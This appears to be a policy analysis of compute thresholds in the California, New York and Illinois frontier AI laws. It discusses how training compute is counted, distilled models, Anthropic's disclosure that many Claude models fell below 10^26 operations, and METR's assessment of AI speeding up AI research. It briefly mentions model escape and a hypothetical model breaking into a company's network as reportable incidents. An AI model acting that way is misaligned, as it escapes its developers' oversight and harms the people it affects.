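SB 53 is clearer than the EU guidelines about reinforcement learning because it names it explicitly. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both the operations a model uses for its practice attempts and those that adjust its parameters. The total becomes uncertain when the training is less orderly than in the table.

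The count is less clear when a company makes several models from the same base. Suppose that after the first round the company trains one copy to write software and another to do chemistry, adding 1.5 × 10^25 operations to each. Each copy has a total of 9.5 × 10^25, but the company has spent 1.1 × 10^26 on the whole family. Counting each copy separately seems the better reading, because the chemistry training contributed nothing to the software model. The summary in Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) fits this reading, since it refers to modifications "applied to the model". But if the company later merges the two copies, the merged model benefits from all 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Both branches then count under the Commission's guidelines, while SB 53 has no rule on merging.

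The text also does not address training data written by another model. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 10^25 operations to write five trillion tokens. If the company had trained on those tokens, counting the compute used to write them would raise the second-round total from 9.2 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26. The EU counts this compute if the data is private, but not the compute used to train the model that wrote the data. In California, a developer could plausibly argue that neither kind of compute is part of the "original training run".

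That phrase also suggests that small trial runs before the main one don't count. Failed attempts at later training are harder to classify. If the company ran the second round twice and threw away the first result, it would have used 1.04 × 10^26 operations in all, of which only 9.2 × 10^25 shaped the model it kept. The smaller figure makes more sense as a measure of the model, and the EU guidelines exclude failed experiments. But a developer whose AI systems run thousands of experiments could use far more compute to find a training method than to do the final run, and under this reading its total would exclude those experiments.

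A company just below the threshold counts its own compute and has an interest in whichever answer to each of these questions gives the lower total. SB 53 doesn't require the company to notify the state when it crosses 10^26 or to publish how much compute it used. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 gives no agency the power to settle the counting questions by regulation.

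### The yearly review

The Legislature expected the definitions to go out of date, so it required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update all three. The law's stated aim is for "frontier model" to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Like the EU's standard, this one moves as the technology improves.

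The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consult the public and look at federal and international definitions. A developer can tell early whether it will meet a compute threshold, whereas capability tests need a finished model. Revenue is easy to establish and check from a company's accounts, but is a poor guide to what its models can do. Adjusting the compute figure or relying more on company size therefore fits the criteria better than testing models directly.

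They don't say which way the figure should move. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering older, weaker ones. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months, which would cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold in roughly four and a half years. The estimates in *The Closing Window* imply a much faster fall. But a forecast in Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but only if developers keep making their training runs larger.

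An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed a quicker response. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill once covered some foundation models below the compute threshold and let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Amendments removed both provisions and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI had addressed the main objections to letting agencies update a law's scope, which are that they might overreach or lack the expertise. The institute suggested regular reviews with fixed procedures and timelines. California adopted the regular reviews but left decisions about changing the law's scope to the Legislature.

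That makes any change slow. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took effect almost a year later. On the same timetable, a change recommended in January 2027 would apply from the start of 2028. By then, at the rates in *The Closing Window*, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2027 would take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

The California Department of Technology had not published its first report by early December 2026. It accepted public comments on the three definitions until the end of May. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January deadline but no filing when last checked in August. A separate Government Operations Agency report, announced in November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even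 stronger* (2026), recommends much broader state powers over AI developers.

Also in November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues. They say that which companies the law should cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also say the state will have to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. They describe SB 53 as existing largely to produce evidence, with companies disclosing what they know about their models, officials checking it, and lawmakers using the results to write better rules.

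On that view, a badly placed threshold also weakens the process meant to correct it. If a company's most capable model takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 doesn't require the company to send California any assessment of the model. The Department of Technology then has to find out from other sources that the definition needs to change.

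## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law: what they change

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Unlike SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, the bill covered some small models because a larger model had been used to train them. The legislature has since removed this trigger and rewritten the act to follow SB 53 closely. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires a yearly independent audit.

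### What New York changed

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so it may technically have been in force for about a week before the amendments postponed the whole act to January 2027.

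The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the bill as passed, and New York State Senate (2026) is the amended text.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same, expressly including later training |
| Training-cost test | More than $100 million | None |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Frontier models too, if training cost more than $5 million | No special rule |
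| Developer size | More than $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Release restriction | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, but a transparency report is due by release |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

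The original law's $100 million cost test raised its effective compute threshold above 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to cost $100 million. If cloud prices had halved, it would have needed 2.9 × 10^26. Dropping the test therefore widened the law's coverage slightly. The amended text also makes clear that reinforcement learning counts, which was unclear in the June text.

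The new developer test, by contrast, loosens the rules for a well-funded company with few customers. A company that spends $200 million on training but earns little would have been a large developer under the June text. Now it has to provide only the basic transparency report and incident reports, and the Attorney General cannot seek penalties from it.

The release restriction was the strictest part of the June text. A large developer could not deploy a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes committed by the AI itself. "Deploy" included using the model inside the company. The exceptions let a company develop and evaluate such a model and use it to evaluate other frontier models, but not use it to develop other models. Read literally,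 the text counted using a model to design and run experiments for its successor as deployment, so the company would have needed safeguards in place first.

The June text also required developers to describe how they would test whether a model became more dangerous when run with more computing power or when used to create another frontier model. It dealt with inference compute and automated AI research more directly than SB 53 does, though only for models already covered. The amended act instead adopts California's narrower meaning of "deploy" and its requirement for confidential summaries of risks from internal use. In New York, however, developers must submit these summaries every three months unless the state's office agrees to another schedule.

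The amended text keeps the 72-hour deadline, but far fewer events now trigger it. The June text covered theft or escape of a model, failure of important controls, and a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text uses California's narrow definition. If a frontier model broke into a company's network without injuring anyone, its developer might well have had to report it to the state under the June text, but probably wouldn't have to under the amended one.

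### How the distillation clause worked

The RAISE bill extended its coverage to models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. California's vetoed SB 1047 had instead covered models made by fine-tuning, in which the new model starts from the old one's parameters.

The first version of the bill, printed by the New York State Senate in March 2025, covered models distilled from frontier models, whatever they cost to train. By June, legislators had added the $5 million minimum, based on the cloud price of the compute used in the distilled model's final training run. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the main threshold.

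The clause also required the teacher to have passed both the 10^26 and the $100 million tests. The student had to be smaller, have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and be trained through supervised learning, which uses examples of the desired output.

These conditions would have been hard to apply. As with the EU's one-third test for modified models, an outsider who didn't know the original model's compute couldn't have told whether the clause applied. A student that equalled its teacher only at hacking might not have had "similar" capabilities overall. If the teacher only graded the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, the developer could have argued that this wasn't supervised learning. The clause also wouldn't have covered a model distilled from the student, because the student hadn't met the 10^26 test itself.

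### A small model under three texts

Suppose a lab trains a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^26 operations and costs about $210 million. The teacher then generates two trillion tokens of text. The lab trains a 70-billion-parameter student model on that text and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary data, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations and costs about $5.9 million. The student is nearly as good as the teacher at most tasks, including breaking into computer networks.

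Under the June text, the student counts as a frontier model and the lab as a large developer. The lab must have a written safety protocol and safeguards in place before it deploys the student, and may not deploy it if the risk is unreasonable.

Suppose a start-up buys the same two trillion tokens from the lab and trains an identical student. The student is still a frontier model, but the start-up has no duties because it has spent only $5.9 million, and a large developer is one that has spent more than $100 million. It would have to train 18 such students to pass that threshold. A student with half as many parameters would cost about $2.9 million and would not be a frontier model, whoever trained it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) makes the distillation clause sound broader than it was by listing $5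 million of distillation among the criteria for a large developer.

The amended New York act and SB 53 define a frontier model in the same words, and neither company's student meets that definition. Training each student took about a twelfth of the compute threshold. Even if the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations the teacher used to write the text also count, the total is only 1.24 × 10^25. That total would put the student over the EU's lower threshold, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data.

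The result changes if the lab makes its small model by cutting parts out of the teacher's network and retraining what remains. The small model starts from the teacher's parameters, so the retraining looks like a "material modification" of a "preceding foundation model", and the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations should count. A student trained from scratch on the teacher's outputs has new parameters, and its training leaves the teacher unchanged, so the teacher's operations don't count under the current texts, even if the two small models are equally capable.

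The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. Removing the clause mainly ends coverage of the small models that leading labs distil from their own largest ones. The clause imposed no duties on the start-up, and it would not have applied when the teacher model, however powerful, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

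### New York's new office

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, is responsible for the act. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, as deputy director (Newsday, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened registration on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January (Ward, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The Attorney General is also hiring for a new unit to enforce the law.

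Large frontier developers must register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and can be fined $1,000 a day if they don't. The registration form must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts. The act doesn't require the form to list the company's models or training compute, but DIGIT can ask for more information.

DIGIT can also make rules to implement the act, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. It could decide, for example, whether developers must count the compute used to generate training data or the compute used in training runs they later discarded. It probably couldn't restore the distillation clause, because the act itself defines "frontier model" and applies only to frontier models.

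New York's act covers less than California's in two smaller ways. It has no whistleblower section, and it doesn't encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

Both states' laws could also face a federal challenge. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation, according to Newsday.

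### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. It uses the same compute threshold, counting rule and revenue test as the other two states' laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws create a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. That standard would not cover the distilled student model in the example, because the Illinois law has no distillation clause either.

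Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

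The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, and assesses its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test whether a model is safe. But to check that the company has published every transparency report it owes, the auditor needs to know which of the company's models are frontier models. That gives the auditor a reason to examine the compute figures for models reported as just below 10^26. Neither the California nor the New York law requires an outsider to do this. But a company that says it has never crossed the threshold needs no audit, so no auditor would check its figures.

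Illinois also defines a frontier developer differently. California and New York include anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while Illinois uses the present tense, "trains". A company that crossed 10^26 once and has since trained only smaller, more efficient models could argue that it no longer qualifies in Illinois. A court might reject this, especially if the company still sells the older model.

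Employees may be better protected in Illinois if a dangerous model falls below the threshold. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who warn a government agency, in good faith, of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It applies even if the employee doesn't work on safety and the employer hasn't trained a frontier model or broken any law.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but companies don't need a safety framework or an audit until 2028. Incident reports go to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Illinois and New York both copied California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger.

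Only the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois can change the 10^26 figure in their states' laws. A version of SB 1047 described by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute figure from January 2027. The first official recommendations in New York and Illinois are due later than California's.

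| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| What counts toward it | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same | Same |
| Developer test | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Trains, or begins to train, a frontier model; same revenue test |
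| Release duty | Publish a transparency report by release | Same | Same |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can update the definition | Legislature; yearly recommendations due from January 2027 | Legislature; yearly reports from January 2028 | Legislature; yearly reports from January 2029 |

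## Claude models trained below 10^26 operations, and the proposal to lower the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That puts them below the threshold in all three state laws.

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, made the disclosure in his article on measuring model capabilities, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect, made it on X. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need, and that many of the models took far less than 10^26 operations.

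Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. 机器之心 reports a further prediction from the same article that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Spending figures from the research group Epoch AI fit this view. In each of the three cases it examined, most of the money for research compute went to something other than the final training runs of released models. (Research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so its share of the operations may be smaller than its share of the spending.) A company can therefore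 use more compute every year while each of its models stays below the threshold.

Anthropic had expected its models to exceed 10^26 operations. According to a note on the blog of Willison (2025), a software developer, the company said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 operations. Nearly two years later, most new Claude models were still below the threshold.

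### Which models are below the threshold

Anthropic has not published a total for any model, named the models that took more than 10^26 operations, or explained its counting method. McCandlish did clarify that the figures include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic therefore didn't reach the low totals by leaving out reinforcement learning, which the state laws count.

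How synthetic data is treated is still unknown. This could determine whether a model near the 10^26 threshold crosses it, because SB 53, unlike the EU's guidelines, doesn't settle whether the compute used to generate private training data counts.

Outsiders can only guess which Claude models are on which side of the 10^26 line. The main Claude sizes, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, while Fable, the closely related Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 took more. Nesov had previously estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations, which was at least three times too high if the new guess is right.

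Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a Mythos model through distillation. If so, a model below the threshold would have gained some of its ability from one above it, and neither the state laws nor the EU's guidelines would count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller one's total.

How much the disclosure undermines the state thresholds depends on which models fall below them. 机器之心 gives scores from Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4, two points below Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. If Opus 5.5 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the thresholds miss a model almost as capable as Anthropic's best. If Nesov is right, they still cover the company's most capable models and mostly miss those that were near the frontier earlier in the year.

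The disclosure covers only released models. Anthropic also had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model, which the company uses internally, scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. SB 53 requires risk summaries for a model's internal use only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the November model did.

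### What Anthropic still owes

The word "most" implies that at least one Claude model released in 2026 took 10^26 operations or more. If any Claude model has exceeded that figure, Anthropic, whose revenue is far above $500 million, remains a large frontier developer under California law and must keep following a safety framework.

California requires no transparency, risk or incident reports on Claude models below the threshold, and New York won't either when its rules take effect in January 2027. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but it decides what to include, and the state can't penalise an omission unless the result is a false or misleading statement about the risks of its frontier models.

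Illinois's law covers a company that "trains" a frontier model, so whether it covers Anthropic may depend on the company's future runs. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has voluntarily postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov expects that run to start in January and use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which would settle whether the law covers Anthropic.

In the EU, a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is above the 10^25 threshold, so Anthropic must meet the full set of duties for it. Anthropic has said that many models took far less than 10^26 operations, but that doesn't establish whether any took less than 10^25.

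Companies that have never crossed 10^26 operations are a bigger problem for the state laws. If Kaplan's prediction is right, a new company could reach the frontier and stay there without ever meeting the laws' definition of a frontier developer.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

To say how quickly algorithms improve, researchers need to compare the capability of models released years apart. Single benchmarks are poor for this because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale, using this formula:

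expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its α at 1. The formula then predicts a WinoGrande score of 83% for the original GPT-4, whose fitted capability is 1.60, and 93% for GPT-5, whose fitted capability is 2.65. The scores are close because WinoGrande is easy for both models, and harder benchmarks separate them more clearly.

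Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. On this scale, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

Researchers can measure efficiency by combining capability scores with training compute. Suppose a model released in 2024 reached a capability score of 2.0 with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a 2025 model reached the same score with 10^25. Efficiency would have improved sixfold in a year. Ho and colleagues also estimate an improvement of about sixfold a year from real data, which they describe as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

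The estimate is uncertain partly because researchers also have to estimate training compute, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders have been overestimating it for Claude models. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not change the measured rate of progress, but if that factor grew over time, efficiency has improved faster than the data showed.

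A single capability score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves interpreting images. The compute needed for the abilities that concern legislators most, hacking and work on biological weapons, could therefore fall faster or more slowly than the average.

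The rate also depends on the size of the training run, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a hypothetical model design that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested the design only on small runs would miss most of its value. A developer trying to reproduce an old capability with a much smaller run may likewise not get the full benefit of newer improvements.

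*The Closing Window* collects estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so sixfold is towards the lower end. The rate may also be changing as AI systems do more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure that effect inside Anthropic.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need this many after t years:

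C / g^t

The requirement falls tenfold when g^t = 10, which takes t = log 10 / log g years. That is 1.29 years, or about 15 months, for g = 6, and about 25 months for g = 3.

President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, just over three years before Anthropic's disclosure. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that required 10^26 operations then would require about 4 × 10^23 now, or about 3 × 10^24 if it improved threefold a year. Both figures are below even the EU's threshold. The true figures may be higher, because some of the new methods work less well in smaller runs.

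The formula applies to a developer that uses the best available methods. A company whose methods are two years behind still needs the older, larger amount of compute. A fixed threshold therefore stops covering the most skilled developers first, though they are the most likely to build dangerous new models, and still covers companies that reach ordinary results inefficiently.

Nesov's guesses about Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, provide a more recent example. Suppose the model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods have since made training about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, which is the state threshold. If efficiency then improved sixfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10^25 in about March 2028.

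### The proposal to start at 10^25

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. This would match the EU's figure and bring Claude models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations under American rules. Developers that sell in the EU already have to count operations at that level.

Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which reached the press in October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the company's existing policy proposals. It left out some newer ones, including ideas about slowing frontier development, because Anthropic was still working out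 whether they could become law.

The reported terms use two tests for different purposes:

| Test in the draft bill | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 operations | Decides which models count as frontier models |
| Imminent, catastrophic risk: more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Decides when the government may block a model |

The first test appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The damage and casualty figures come from TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which draws on a copy that Politico obtained. These figures are close to those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of risks that would justify government action.

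The draft would therefore subject more models to examination than the state laws do, but would let the government stop very few of them. This follows Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute only as a first filter. But the closer examination that follows has to be good enough to show that a catastrophe is imminent. Some critics quoted by Tech Times UK thought the draft let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. Mowshowitz also found the terms too weak, and objected to Anthropic offering Congress a compromise as its opening position.

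Lowering the threshold tenfold gains only limited time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in June 2026, when Anthropic first made the proposal, will need only 10^25 by about September 2027. If it improves threefold a year, this will happen in about July 2028. If a federal bill took at least as long as SB 53 to take effect, most of the time gained could pass before the law applied to anyone. Congress would have to lower the threshold again soon afterwards or give an agency the power to do so.

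### The objection that start-ups would be covered

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the draft in a post on 17 October. According to 24/7 Wall St., he thought that some of its ideas could be reasonable if applied only to true frontier companies, but that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

On 30 November Sacks added that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, which would give the leading laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports this argument. It also reports that the leading models supposedly take about 10^27 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^25 would be 100 times too low to single them out.

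Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they were above it at all. A threshold near 10^27 would not have covered them. Other frontier models may well take 10^27 operations, but the threshold has to be low enough to cover the most efficient ones.

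The argument about costs is stronger. At Heim and Koessler's prices, few start-ups can afford a run of 10^26 operations, but many can afford the $7 million for a run of 10^25. If the threshold were lowered to 10^25, the cost of compute would no longer keep small companies outside the law.

Small developers could be exempted directly. Anthropic's proposal, as 机器之心 describes it, would lower the threshold only for large developers. Under a revenue test like California's, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would be far too small to count as a large developer, so the lower threshold wouldn't apply to it. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue and an identical model would be covered.

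This answers most of the objection as it applies to today's start-ups, but Sacks was talking about what would happen "eventually". A revenue limit fixed in dollars will catch more companies as the industry grows, including some whose models are far from the frontier. A company close to the limit might also avoid growing past it. Congress could reduce both effects by raising the limit over time or phasing in the duties, so they are better reasons to design the size test carefully than to keep the compute threshold at 10^26.

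A revenue test also misses a well-funded laboratory with few customers. New York's test has this gap now that it no longer measures spending on training. The EU has no company-size test for its systemic-risk class, so it already covers start-ups whose models cross 10^25 operations.

### How many models a lower threshold would cover

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 operations and only two had taken more than 10^26, according to figures cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Its authors, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast how those numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

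| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 models | 45–148 |

By Kumar and Manning's median figures, lowering the threshold would roughly double the number of models above it. They projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then assumed developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train released models, and divided that amount among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023.

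Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different forecasting model a month later. It is probably the source of the forecast Crowell & Moring cites, of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The range for that date ran from about 10 models if investment slowed to about 80 if AI proved very profitable. For the start of 2030, it was roughly 60 to 530.

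No newer tally of models above either threshold has been found, but there is some evidence about both forecasts' assumption that the largest training runs would keep growing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, although each earlier GPT release had been far larger than the one before. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also smaller than outsiders had thought.

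This evidence probably affects the forecast for 10^26 more than the one for 10^25. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, rather than the 3 × 10^26 that outsiders had estimated, falls below the higher threshold but stays above the lower one. The gap between the number of models above each threshold would then be larger than the forecasts suggest, and lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would more than double the number of models covered.

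Regulators' workload could be smaller or larger than these forecasts would lead one to expect. Both forecasts count models regardless of who trained them, so a test of developer size would remove some. Kumar and Manning also point out that some models will be available only outside the regulated market, such as in China, and that others may be too narrow to qualify as general-purpose. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model, so a law that required a separate report for each released version would produce many more reports than the number of models in its forecast.

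Some duties depend more on the number of companies covered than on the number of models. Under SB 53, a developer with ten covered models needs only one safety framework, but may need a transparency report for each model. Lowering the threshold would mostly mean more reports for companies already covered, while newly covered companies would have to pay to set up a compliance system.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

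Legislators could cover every model whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest run so far, instead of choosing a fixed number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* calls this a "frontier-connected threshold". If the factor were ten, the median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that roughly flat forecast, whereas with a fixed threshold the forecast number of newly covered models rises every year.

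But a relative threshold would work badly for Anthropic's models. If the company's next run takes 1.5 × 10^27 operations, as Nesov guesses, and is the largest so far, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26. New models that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations would then be even further below the threshold than they would be under the current line of 10^26. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would still cover them.

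The relative threshold would also make a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations couldn't be sure the law would cover the model, because a rival might finish a run of 2 × 10^27 first. The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. It could collect the figures confidentially and publish a new threshold once a year, but the law would then have to require developers to report their compute, which SB 53 doesn't do.

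Fixed and relative thresholds fail differently because they serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the largest runs has to rise as quickly as those runs grow, while one meant to cover a particular dangerous capability has to fall as quickly as algorithms improve. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend over the past decade, and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, then over two years the first threshold would rise from 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^27, and the second would fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24.

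Without a company-size test, the falling threshold would soon cover too many models to be practical. At a sixfold annual improvement, it would fall from 10^26 to 10^23 in just under four years. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23, the European Commission's threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. A size test would limit the list to large companies' models, but the regulator would still have to work out which of those were dangerous, and the compute figure could no longer help.

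## METR's assessment of Anthropic: how far AI speeds AI research

The estimates of how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date assume that training efficiency improves at a steady rate, but that rate may rise if AI systems do more of the research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, spent part of 2026 examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. In November METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was the main reason.

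### Eleven weeks of access

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

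Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

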